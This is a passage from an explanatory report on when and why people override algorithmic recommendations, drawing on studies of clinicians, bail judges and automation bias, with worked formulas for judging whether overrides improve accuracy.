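Expertise may help people limit their distrust to the part that failed. The pilots and signallers had far more experience than the students who watched gauges, but their tasks also differed, and the pilot study had no novice group. According to Lopez and colleagues, one of the drone studies that found a pull-down involved military cadets, who may have known the system. Time with the particular tool could matter more than general expertise. Three of the few studies that found selective trust ran over several days, while most others gave people about an hour or less with the tool.

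Feedback seems to only partly limit distrust to the outputs that failed. In a drone study by Walliser and colleagues, feedback on each component stopped people from trusting all the components equally, but an unreliable component still lowered trust in the others. Geels and colleagues found similar results. Both studies told people how the aids had performed, which doctors often do not learn after they dismiss an alert.

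The evidence that visible differences keep distrust from spreading is weaker. Kluck and colleagues gave people drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but faulty drones still lowered trust in the others. Different names and suggested capabilities made no clear difference to the fighter pilots either. Giving each room its own voice changed students' trust ratings, but this is one experiment with an unusual result in the comparison group.

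Lopez and colleagues also suggest that time pressure and a second task leave people too little freedom to treat each aid separately. That may partly explain the pull-down in the gauge experiments, but Rice and Geels found this effect even without a second task. None of these conditions is firmly established. Long experience combined with clear feedback on each part looks most promising, and an experiment could vary the two separately.

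### Distrust that spreads to other tasks and systems

A general-purpose language model performs many tasks through the same interface, so users may have few cues that its accuracy varies across tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

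People who ended one task with a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate about three to four points higher. Some of this link could come from people who rate any AI highly. But the researchers randomized the task order, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations for the next when the analysis left out their own estimates. So expectations partly carried over. Participants who expected the AI to be right were more likely to let it answer, so a bad experience with grammar could reduce their use of its much better answers about pictures.

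Some failures may spread distrust further than others. People infer too much from an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy, according to a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). A hospital tool that misreads a patient's age might therefore lose more of its users' trust than one that misses a rare disease, even if the age error has no bearing on its other outputs.

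People also generalise from one organisation's AI to another's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies in which 3,724 participants learned about failures in government services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than from one person's failure to another person.

Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see algorithms as more like one another than humans are. People tend to see members of groups they do not belong to as similar, and in a separate check, 300 respondents rated how far humans and algorithms belonged to their own group. Humans averaged 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. Real government systems come from many suppliers and agencies, so they may be much less alike than people think.

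These participants only read about the systems they judged and had no recommendations to override. Still, the finding suggests that a doctor could start to distrust her own hospital's sepsis model after reading about a failure elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues cite Richardson and colleagues, who found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people may find it hard to view one AI differently from the rest.

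Some users report making distinctions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust in language models, and more combined general confidence with caution.

### Sepsis and antibiotic advice

Clinicians may follow one recommendation and reject the next without having seen the tool fail in between. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the records of four real patients with sepsis and asked them to decide whether to change each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians decided on the first patient without AI and saw a model's recommendation for the other three. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors usually did.

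The clinicians' decisions fully matched the model's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they didn't. The researchers recorded the clinicians thinking aloud and found four patterns. Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but delaying the vasopressor. Three considered each recommendation and followed it either completely or not at all, while two relied on at least part of it in every decision.

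The inconsistency partly depended on how sure the clinicians felt. One accepted the model's advice for a patient they felt ambivalent about, but confidently rejected its vasopressor dose for another patient. Several in the negotiating group were more open to unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable. A log would show these clinicians overriding the tool inconsistently, but their trust in it may not have changed.

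One clinician doubted the whole tool after one odd recommendation. When the model recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, the clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Other objections were to one part of the output. The model could recommend as little as 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A clinician could distrust such doses and still value the model's advice on which treatment to give.

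Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan. This fits the private-information explanation, but the clinicians could not examine the patients in the study, and the researchers had kept useful extra information out of the case descriptions. The clinicians therefore based their overrides mainly on their training, treatment guidelines and experience.

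Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested antibiotic advice on cases for which they had defined a correct answer. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals decided whether each of 12 patients could switch from intravenous to oral treatment. In one condition, the clinicians had the usual patient data and a national decision aid. In the other, they also saw recommendations from an AI model and a guideline-based system. When the AI's advice was wrong, the clinicians often kept to their own decision. This was probably not because they had lost trust in the AI, since they had little chance to see it fail.

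The added advice made no meaningful difference in most of the 12 cases, so the clinicians may have paid little attention to any of it, correct or wrong, rather than spotting the errors. They opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of the cases where they could. To show that clinicians override selectively, a study has to find that they follow correct advice more than wrong advice, by more than their decisions without advice would explain.

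The clearest effect was in a case where both systems correctly advised against switching. Most clinicians who did not see the advice chose to switch, but most of those who saw it did not. The support also made switching less likely across all 504 decisions. Clinicians may have been more willing to accept cautious advice. If so, their overrides would depend on what the tool recommended, whether or not it had failed before. Half of the clinicians disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, so asking them might not have revealed this pattern.

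### Separating the sources of variation

A 50% override rate can come from differences between users, differences between kinds of output, or variation in how one user treats similar cases. The table shows this with invented override rates for two doctors who receive equal numbers of interaction and dose warnings.

| Source of variation | Doctor A, interactions | Doctor A, doses | Doctor B, interactions | Doctor B, doses |
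|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between doctors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Between kinds of warning | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Within each doctor | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, each doctor is fairly consistent, and the records look inconsistent only when combined. Selective distrust would produce the pattern in the second row, although the interaction warnings might also be mostly wrong. In the third row, neither the doctor nor the kind of warning predicts an override, so overrides must depend on the details of the case, the circumstances or chance.

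When each person makes only a few decisions, chance alone can make users look like different types. In the sepsis study, the model influenced 27 of the 72 decisions made with its advice, or 37.5%. If every clinician had been equally likely to be influenced each time, about six of the 24 would have ignored the model in all three decisions. Seven actually did. Sivaraman and colleagues also considered what the clinicians said, so the groups may reflect real differences, but the counts alone do not show this.

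With more data, a statistical model can estimate the influences together. One simple version is

log odds of an override = *u* + *k* + *βS* + *δO* + *ωW*

Here *u* is the user's general tendency to override, and *k* is the tendency for that kind of output to be overridden. *S* is the number of recent failures of the same kind that the user has seen, *O* is the number of failures of other kinds, and *W* is workload. If distrust is selective, *β* should be positive and *δ* close to zero. If it is system-wide, both should be positive. If workload matters, *ω* should be positive. The equation omits private information, so its effects would be part of the unexplained variation unless someone recorded it. Biswas and colleagues used a related model to separate the effects of the person, the task and its place in the sequence.

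The analysis should include only overrides of correct outputs. Suppose a faulty database makes many interaction warnings wrong for a week. A doctor who judges each warning carefully will override more after the first failure because more are wrong. Colleagues who had not seen the failure would be a useful comparison, since a change in the patients or the software would affect them too.

Variation within one user is the hardest to explain, because two cases with identical model inputs may look different to the doctor. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing her the same written case and recommendation twice, some weeks apart and among enough other cases that she is unlikely to remember it. If she follows the advice once and overrides it the other time, the patient's details cannot be the reason. Between the two showings, researchers could also let some doctors see the same kind of output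 fail and let others see a different kind fail. If distrust is selective, only the first group should become more likely to override the repeated case.

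## Whether the overridden outputs were right

Two people can override a tool equally often with very different results. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 800 right and 200 wrong, and two users each override 300 outputs.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs overridden | 240 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60 | 150 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 620 | 800 |

When there are only two options, overriding a right output always creates a mistake and overriding a wrong one corrects a mistake. User A makes 240 new mistakes and corrects 60, so she makes 800 − 240 + 60 = 620 correct decisions. User B makes 150 new mistakes and corrects 150, so she does as well as the tool would have alone.

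If a user overrides *r* right outputs and *w* wrong ones, the number of correct decisions changes by *w* − *r*. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong.

This is a demanding standard when the tool is accurate. User A overrides 30% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, as she would if she chose at random. User B overrides 75% of the wrong outputs and only about 19% of the right ones. She is good at telling them apart, but her overrides add no correct decisions overall because the tool is right four times as often as it is wrong. If the tool were right only half the time, the same skill would add about 280 correct decisions. The standard is stricter when there are more than two options, because a doctor who correctly rejects one dose may choose another wrong dose.

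Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Let *L* be the harm from overriding a right output and *G* the harm avoided by overriding a wrong one. Overriding then does more good than harm if

*w* / (*w* + *r*) > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

When the two harms are equal, the right-hand side is one half, as before. If a tool advises against visiting a family, and missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless visit, only 10% of the overridden outputs have to be wrong for the overrides to be worthwhile, so even User A's would be. With a warning about a severe allergy, the greater harm could come from ignoring a true warning. If that is nine times as bad as changing the drug needlessly, 90% of the overridden warnings have to be wrong, and User B's overrides would do more harm than good.

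### Expert reviews of drug warnings

To apply these rules, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong. For drug warnings, researchers have usually asked experts to review the overrides afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 such studies from a search that ended in early 2019, so it describes older software. Across the studies, reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure came from the outpatient study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

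The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate also varied by type of warning. It ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy warnings and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings.

According to the review, expert teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of warning, using guidelines and earlier studies. They then read the patient's chart and checked whether the doctor's stated reason for the override was acceptable. Common acceptable reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

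An override can therefore be appropriate even when the warning is correct. A doctor may agree that two drugs interact, prescribe both because the patient needs them, and order blood tests to catch any problem early. For this reason, the shares of appropriate overrides in the review cannot simply replace the share of wrong outputs in the break-even rule.

Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But reviewers can agree when applying criteria that are too strict or too lenient. In two intensive-care studies from 2016 and 2017, doctors overrode about 87% and 92% of interaction warnings. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study and 82% in the other. The hospitals and their software may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that the reviewers also had different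 standards.

Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed. All five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides, which is some evidence that the reviewers' verdicts were relevant to patients' health.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), an audit published after the review, covered about 4.4 million warnings at two Saudi hospitals from 2015 to 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden warnings and judged separately whether the software had followed its own rules in showing the warning and whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient.

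They found that the software had shown 246 of the warnings correctly, and that doctors had been right to override 244. These groups must overlap, so in at least 183 cases, about 60% of the sample, the software worked as its designers intended and the doctor was still right to override it. Duplicate-drug warnings, the most common type, help explain this. A doctor who makes up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths can set off several of these warnings without making any mistake.

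The overall figure of 79% appropriate overrides comes from a sample with similar numbers of most types of warning, so it doesn't represent the hospitals' overrides as a whole. Duplicate-drug warnings were almost 80% of all warnings but only 37 of the 307 reviewed. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it would raise the figure to roughly 87%.

That higher figure could be falsely reassuring, because a hospital where most overrides are sensible could still do serious harm with a small number of them. For the two types of drug-allergy warning, the pharmacists judged only 62% and 43% of overrides appropriate. These warnings were less than 1% of the total, so they hardly affect the average, but Alsaidan and colleagues note that the possible consequences range from hives to anaphylactic shock.

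Park and colleagues chose to study warnings that doctors in the Seoul emergency department often overrode, and reviewers considered 340 of 355 overrides justified. Overriding most drug warnings can be good practice when most of them are unhelpful. These results do not generalize to a tool that is usually right.

### A language-model tool in Kenyan clinics

Reviewers reached a very different verdict on clinicians who used a language model in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool called AI Consult and left 51 with the ordinary record system.

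AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It read the notes as the clinician entered them and gave advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. A green signal meant no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The clinician could accept, change or ignore the advice.

A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal, which meant the model had found something wrong or harmful in what the clinician had recorded. Most of these outputs were probably real disagreements, which makes them useful for studying overrides. The panel rated 918 outputs safe and appropriate (494 definitely and 424 mostly), 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

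The panel also judged whether the clinician's decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified. The counts in the table come from the paper's flow diagram.

| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

The total of 716 includes more than bad overrides. In 15 of these decisions, the clinician followed the advice fully and the panel thought this was a mistake. In another 487, more than two-thirds of the total, the clinician followed some of the advice.

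The results therefore depend heavily on whether partial adherence counts as an override. Counting only outright rejections gives an override rate of 23.2% and 214 unjustified overrides, while counting any departure gives a rate of 80.5% and 701 unjustified overrides. A single output could contain several suggestions, and these totals do not show which ones the clinician left out. Skipping a minor test and skipping an urgent referral would both count as partial adherence.

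The outright rejections are easier to interpret, and the panel considered 92% of them unjustified. Clinicians showed some ability to spot bad advice, since they rejected 17 of the 42 outputs that the panel rated unsafe or inappropriate (40%) and 206 of the 918 that it rated safe (22%). But the panel rated so few outputs unsafe or inappropriate that most rejections were still of safe ones. User B had the same problem in a less extreme form.

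The comparison with the break-even rule is approximate, because advice can be safe without being better than the clinician's own plan. The panel members also had not examined the patients. A clinician might have known but not recorded that a patient could not afford a test or had already tried a treatment.

If most of these departures were mistakes, we might expect them to have harmed patients, but the trial does not clearly show how much the advice could have helped. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

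After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They estimate the true effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible.

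At least two explanations could reconcile this with the panel's verdicts. Clinicians may have lost much of the benefit by ignoring good advice, or most patients may have recovered whichever plan the clinician chose. In the second case, departing from the advice could be wrong by the panel's standards and still do no measurable harm. The trial cannot separate the two because it randomised access to the tool, not whether clinicians followed it. The panel did find that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, so the advice had some influence on their work.

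### Outcomes that the court never sees

Courts keep records of what happens after a decision, so researchers can check overrides against events instead of expert opinion. They can find out whether a defendant released before trial missed a hearing or was arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This problem, called selective labels, also affects child-welfare calls that nobody investigates.

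Suppose that a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 12 miss court or commit a crime. The court's records would be the same whether 15 of the 20 jailed defendants would have done so if released, which would make most of her overrides right, or only three would have, which would make most of them wrong.

Overrides in the other direction are easier to check, because when a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining, the court sees the outcome. But the judge presumably released the people who seemed safest, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how those who stayed in detention would have behaved.

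A simple way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is to assume they match released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, that this can fail because judges may respond to things the tool has no data on, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If those things predict crime, the jailed defendants were riskier than released ones with the same score, and the assumption makes the judge's overrides look worse than they were.

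The car-parts retailer could avoid this problem by randomly choosing the stores where it followed the tool. Courts cannot jail people at random, so researchers have had to find other methods.

### Uneven overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Much of the research on overrides in court describes who benefits from them without establishing whether they were right. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require defendants with low or moderate risk scores to pay money bail to leave jail. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, the median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

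A 2019 study reported by The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from lenient recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations for anyone. A statewide racial gap could therefore appear even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. A remedy would then have to address differences between judges as well as how each judge treats individual defendants. A 2025 revision no longer reports the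 racial comparison in its abstract or introduction, so this result is best treated as tentative.

That revision, Albright (2025), concentrates on why judges followed the recommendations. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases. Adding a recommendation still made them 30–40% more likely to choose lenient bail in cases near the cutoff, so it probably did more than give them information. Albright suggests that it gave judges some protection from blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

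It is harder to say what "right" means when the judge and the tool have different goals, as in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state began using a risk score to identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges paid attention to the score. Defendants who just qualified for a recommendation against incarceration were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it. But judges still incarcerated more than half of the people with such a recommendation.

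Judges were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the rise was 15 points.

Many of these overrides look like mistakes if the only goal is to prevent crime, because young people are more likely to reoffend. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the grounds that young people are less to blame. A judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem, meaning that the researcher leaves out something the decision-maker values.

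Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time. They found no statewide effect on racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did increase in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac again conclude that judges' systematic departures from the recommendations suggest other goals.

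To simulate what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, the researchers assumed that incarcerated people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with equal scores. The simulation therefore assumes that judges had no useful information beyond the score.

### A randomised test of pretrial scores

A trial can avoid some of the problem by randomising whether the judge sees the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, for every case. They gave the judge the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and withheld both if it was odd.

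The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. Judges released 74.4% of defendants on a signed promise to return when the scores were provided and 74.8% when they were not, and required a cash payment from the rest. About 27% of defendants whose judges had the scores were later charged with new criminal activity, compared with about 28% of those whose judges did not. Just under 30% of defendants in both groups missed court.

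Because the two groups were alike on average, this comparison doesn't require guessing what individual jailed defendants would have done if released. Showing the scores seems to have changed the overall results very little, but the comparison does not identify which of the judges' overrides were right.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Judges would probably have made most of those choices anyway, since the scores had little effect on decisions. The analysis also found that the recommendations were wrong more often than decisions judges made alone, and that they called for cash bail unnecessarily. At least some of the overrides in this county may therefore have protected defendants from a tool that was too strict.

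Whether a recommendation is too strict depends on how bad a new crime is compared with an unnecessarily harsh decision. Imai and colleagues calculated the best decisions under different assumptions about this comparison. The recommendations appeared too severe unless a new crime was assumed to be bad enough. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a lenient override was correct.

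### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to separate good overrides from bad ones. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, or 18% of all recommendations.

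The law in this city makes the question easier to answer than in Virginia. Bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, which the researchers call misconduct. Judges may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

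Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

*M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, *M*(algorithm) is the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means the judge chose less well than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm but prefers a different release rate has a Δ of zero, however often she overrides it.

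*M*(algorithm) is difficult to estimate because it includes people whom the judge jailed. To estimate it, the researchers use the fact that a defendant's judge depends largely on who is on duty, so the judges see similar defendants on average.

1. Choose a cutoff and take everyone with a risk score at or below it, since the algorithm would release them all.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group that she released and the misconduct rate among those people.
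3. Fit a trend across the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the whole group had gone free.
4. Repeat the process at other cutoffs until there is one to match each judge's overall release rate.

For example, if judges who release 80% of a group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, a straight line gives 14% at full release. The method depends on the trend continuing, but many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far.

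The assignment of judges adds a great deal of information. Without it, the researchers could only have considered two extremes, in which none or all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

With the full method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and the journal version reports the same split. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better with their overrides than they would have by choosing at random.

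The results held up when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation and the definition of misconduct. They also checked whether judges were pursuing other goals, such as favouring certain groups of defendants, and found similar results across race, age and type of charge. However, new arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest.

These judges also had limited opportunity to use private information, because they generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. The report did contain facts that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charges and warnings from the pretrial officer. A judge with time to question defendants might learn more, but she would also pick up more irrelevant impressions.

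The better judges seem to have used the extra facts more selectively. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated cases. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the following work periods. The better judges showed no such fall. It would be hard to defend these overrides as based on private information, because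 the earlier case revealed almost nothing about the later defendants.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines on a heart-rhythm disorder could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

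The good and bad judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to give more discretion to the best 10% of judges could not identify them by counting overrides. The researchers' estimates would not be enough either, because those for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show who belongs in that group.

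## What a low override rate shows

When users follow almost everything a tool recommends, the tool may be very good, or the users may have stopped checking it. A low override rate has at least four possible causes, and each requires different evidence to establish.

| Reason for few overrides | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tool is accurate | Later events or independent reviewers confirm its outputs |
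| Users would have decided the same way | Decisions made before seeing the output match it, as do those of a comparison group in shadow mode, where the model runs but nobody sees its outputs |
| Automation bias | Users follow wrong outputs on cases that they get right without the tool |
| Pressure not to deviate | Staff disagree in private, or override more once doing so needs less time or no approval |

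The reasons can also combine. A clerk may agree with most outputs, miss some of the errors and feel unable to override the errors they do notice.

A low override rate is more informative if the tool's error rate is known. If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and users override a smaller share *o*, they must have followed at least 1 − *o*/*e* of its mistakes. With an error rate of 5% and an override rate of 1%, users followed at least 80% of the mistakes, even if every override was justified. This doesn't prove automation bias, because the users may have had no way to notice the errors.

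### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually test for automation bias by planting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product some credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

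Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. They rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones, so their overrides showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The AI product was simulated, and the figures only compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without any.

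Doctors may catch more errors when they can easily check the evidence themselves. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, which still led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

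A persuasive explanation can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. Some people saw only its answer and confidence level, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

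When the AI was right, its bare answer raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the language model's explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the bare answer and 21.1 with the explanation. The explanation was better on average only because the AI was usually right. If these effects held for a less accurate AI, the bare answer would be the better of the two when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

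But the lay people also overrode too often. Their accuracy with the AI averaged 75.8%, while copying all 12 of its answers would have given them 83.3%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, they would have done better on average by never overriding, even though they would have followed every wrong answer. The same group can show automation bias on some cases and rely too little on the AI in others.

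Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong advice with a convincing explanation did not mislead them as it had the lay people. But their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. The doctors may have resisted bad advice partly because they were reluctant to put any AI answer first.

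Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, reports that medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. The researchers therefore suggest having users commit to a diagnosis first, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A tool that did this would also collect users' first decisions, which most override records lack.

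### Outcomes that contradict the tool

Users who follow a faulty tool might still correct themselves after seeing the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would do so in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

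The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
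| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, because she had treated fewer patients in the second group. To discover the error, she would have to compare only treated patients across the two groups. She would also have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is little evidence of how such patients did without the drug.

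In the second experiment, overall recovery was the same for both labels. But the average physician would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and only about eight "lowly sensitive" ones. Vinas and colleagues think seeing treatment and recovery together so often creates an illusion that the treatment causes the recovery. This fits their finding that physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

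The average rating of 51 for "lowly sensitive" patients in the first experiment was almost exactly right, but this may be a coincidence. Physicians gave a similar rating in the second experiment, where the correct answer was zero, so they may have been choosing the middle of the scale when unsure.

An override log would have been misleading here. If it treated "lowly sensitive" as advice to withhold the drug, it would have recorded the physicians in the first experiment as overriding that advice more than half the time, even though the label lowered their treatment rate by about 34 percentage points.

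Some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. A doctor who assumed that the system had passed proper trials might well trust it over her experience with 60 patients. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible reliance on a protocol, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should have followed the evidence more closely. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of its reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, so a survey of trust would not have identified those who gave it more often.

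### Job centres where staff almost never overrode

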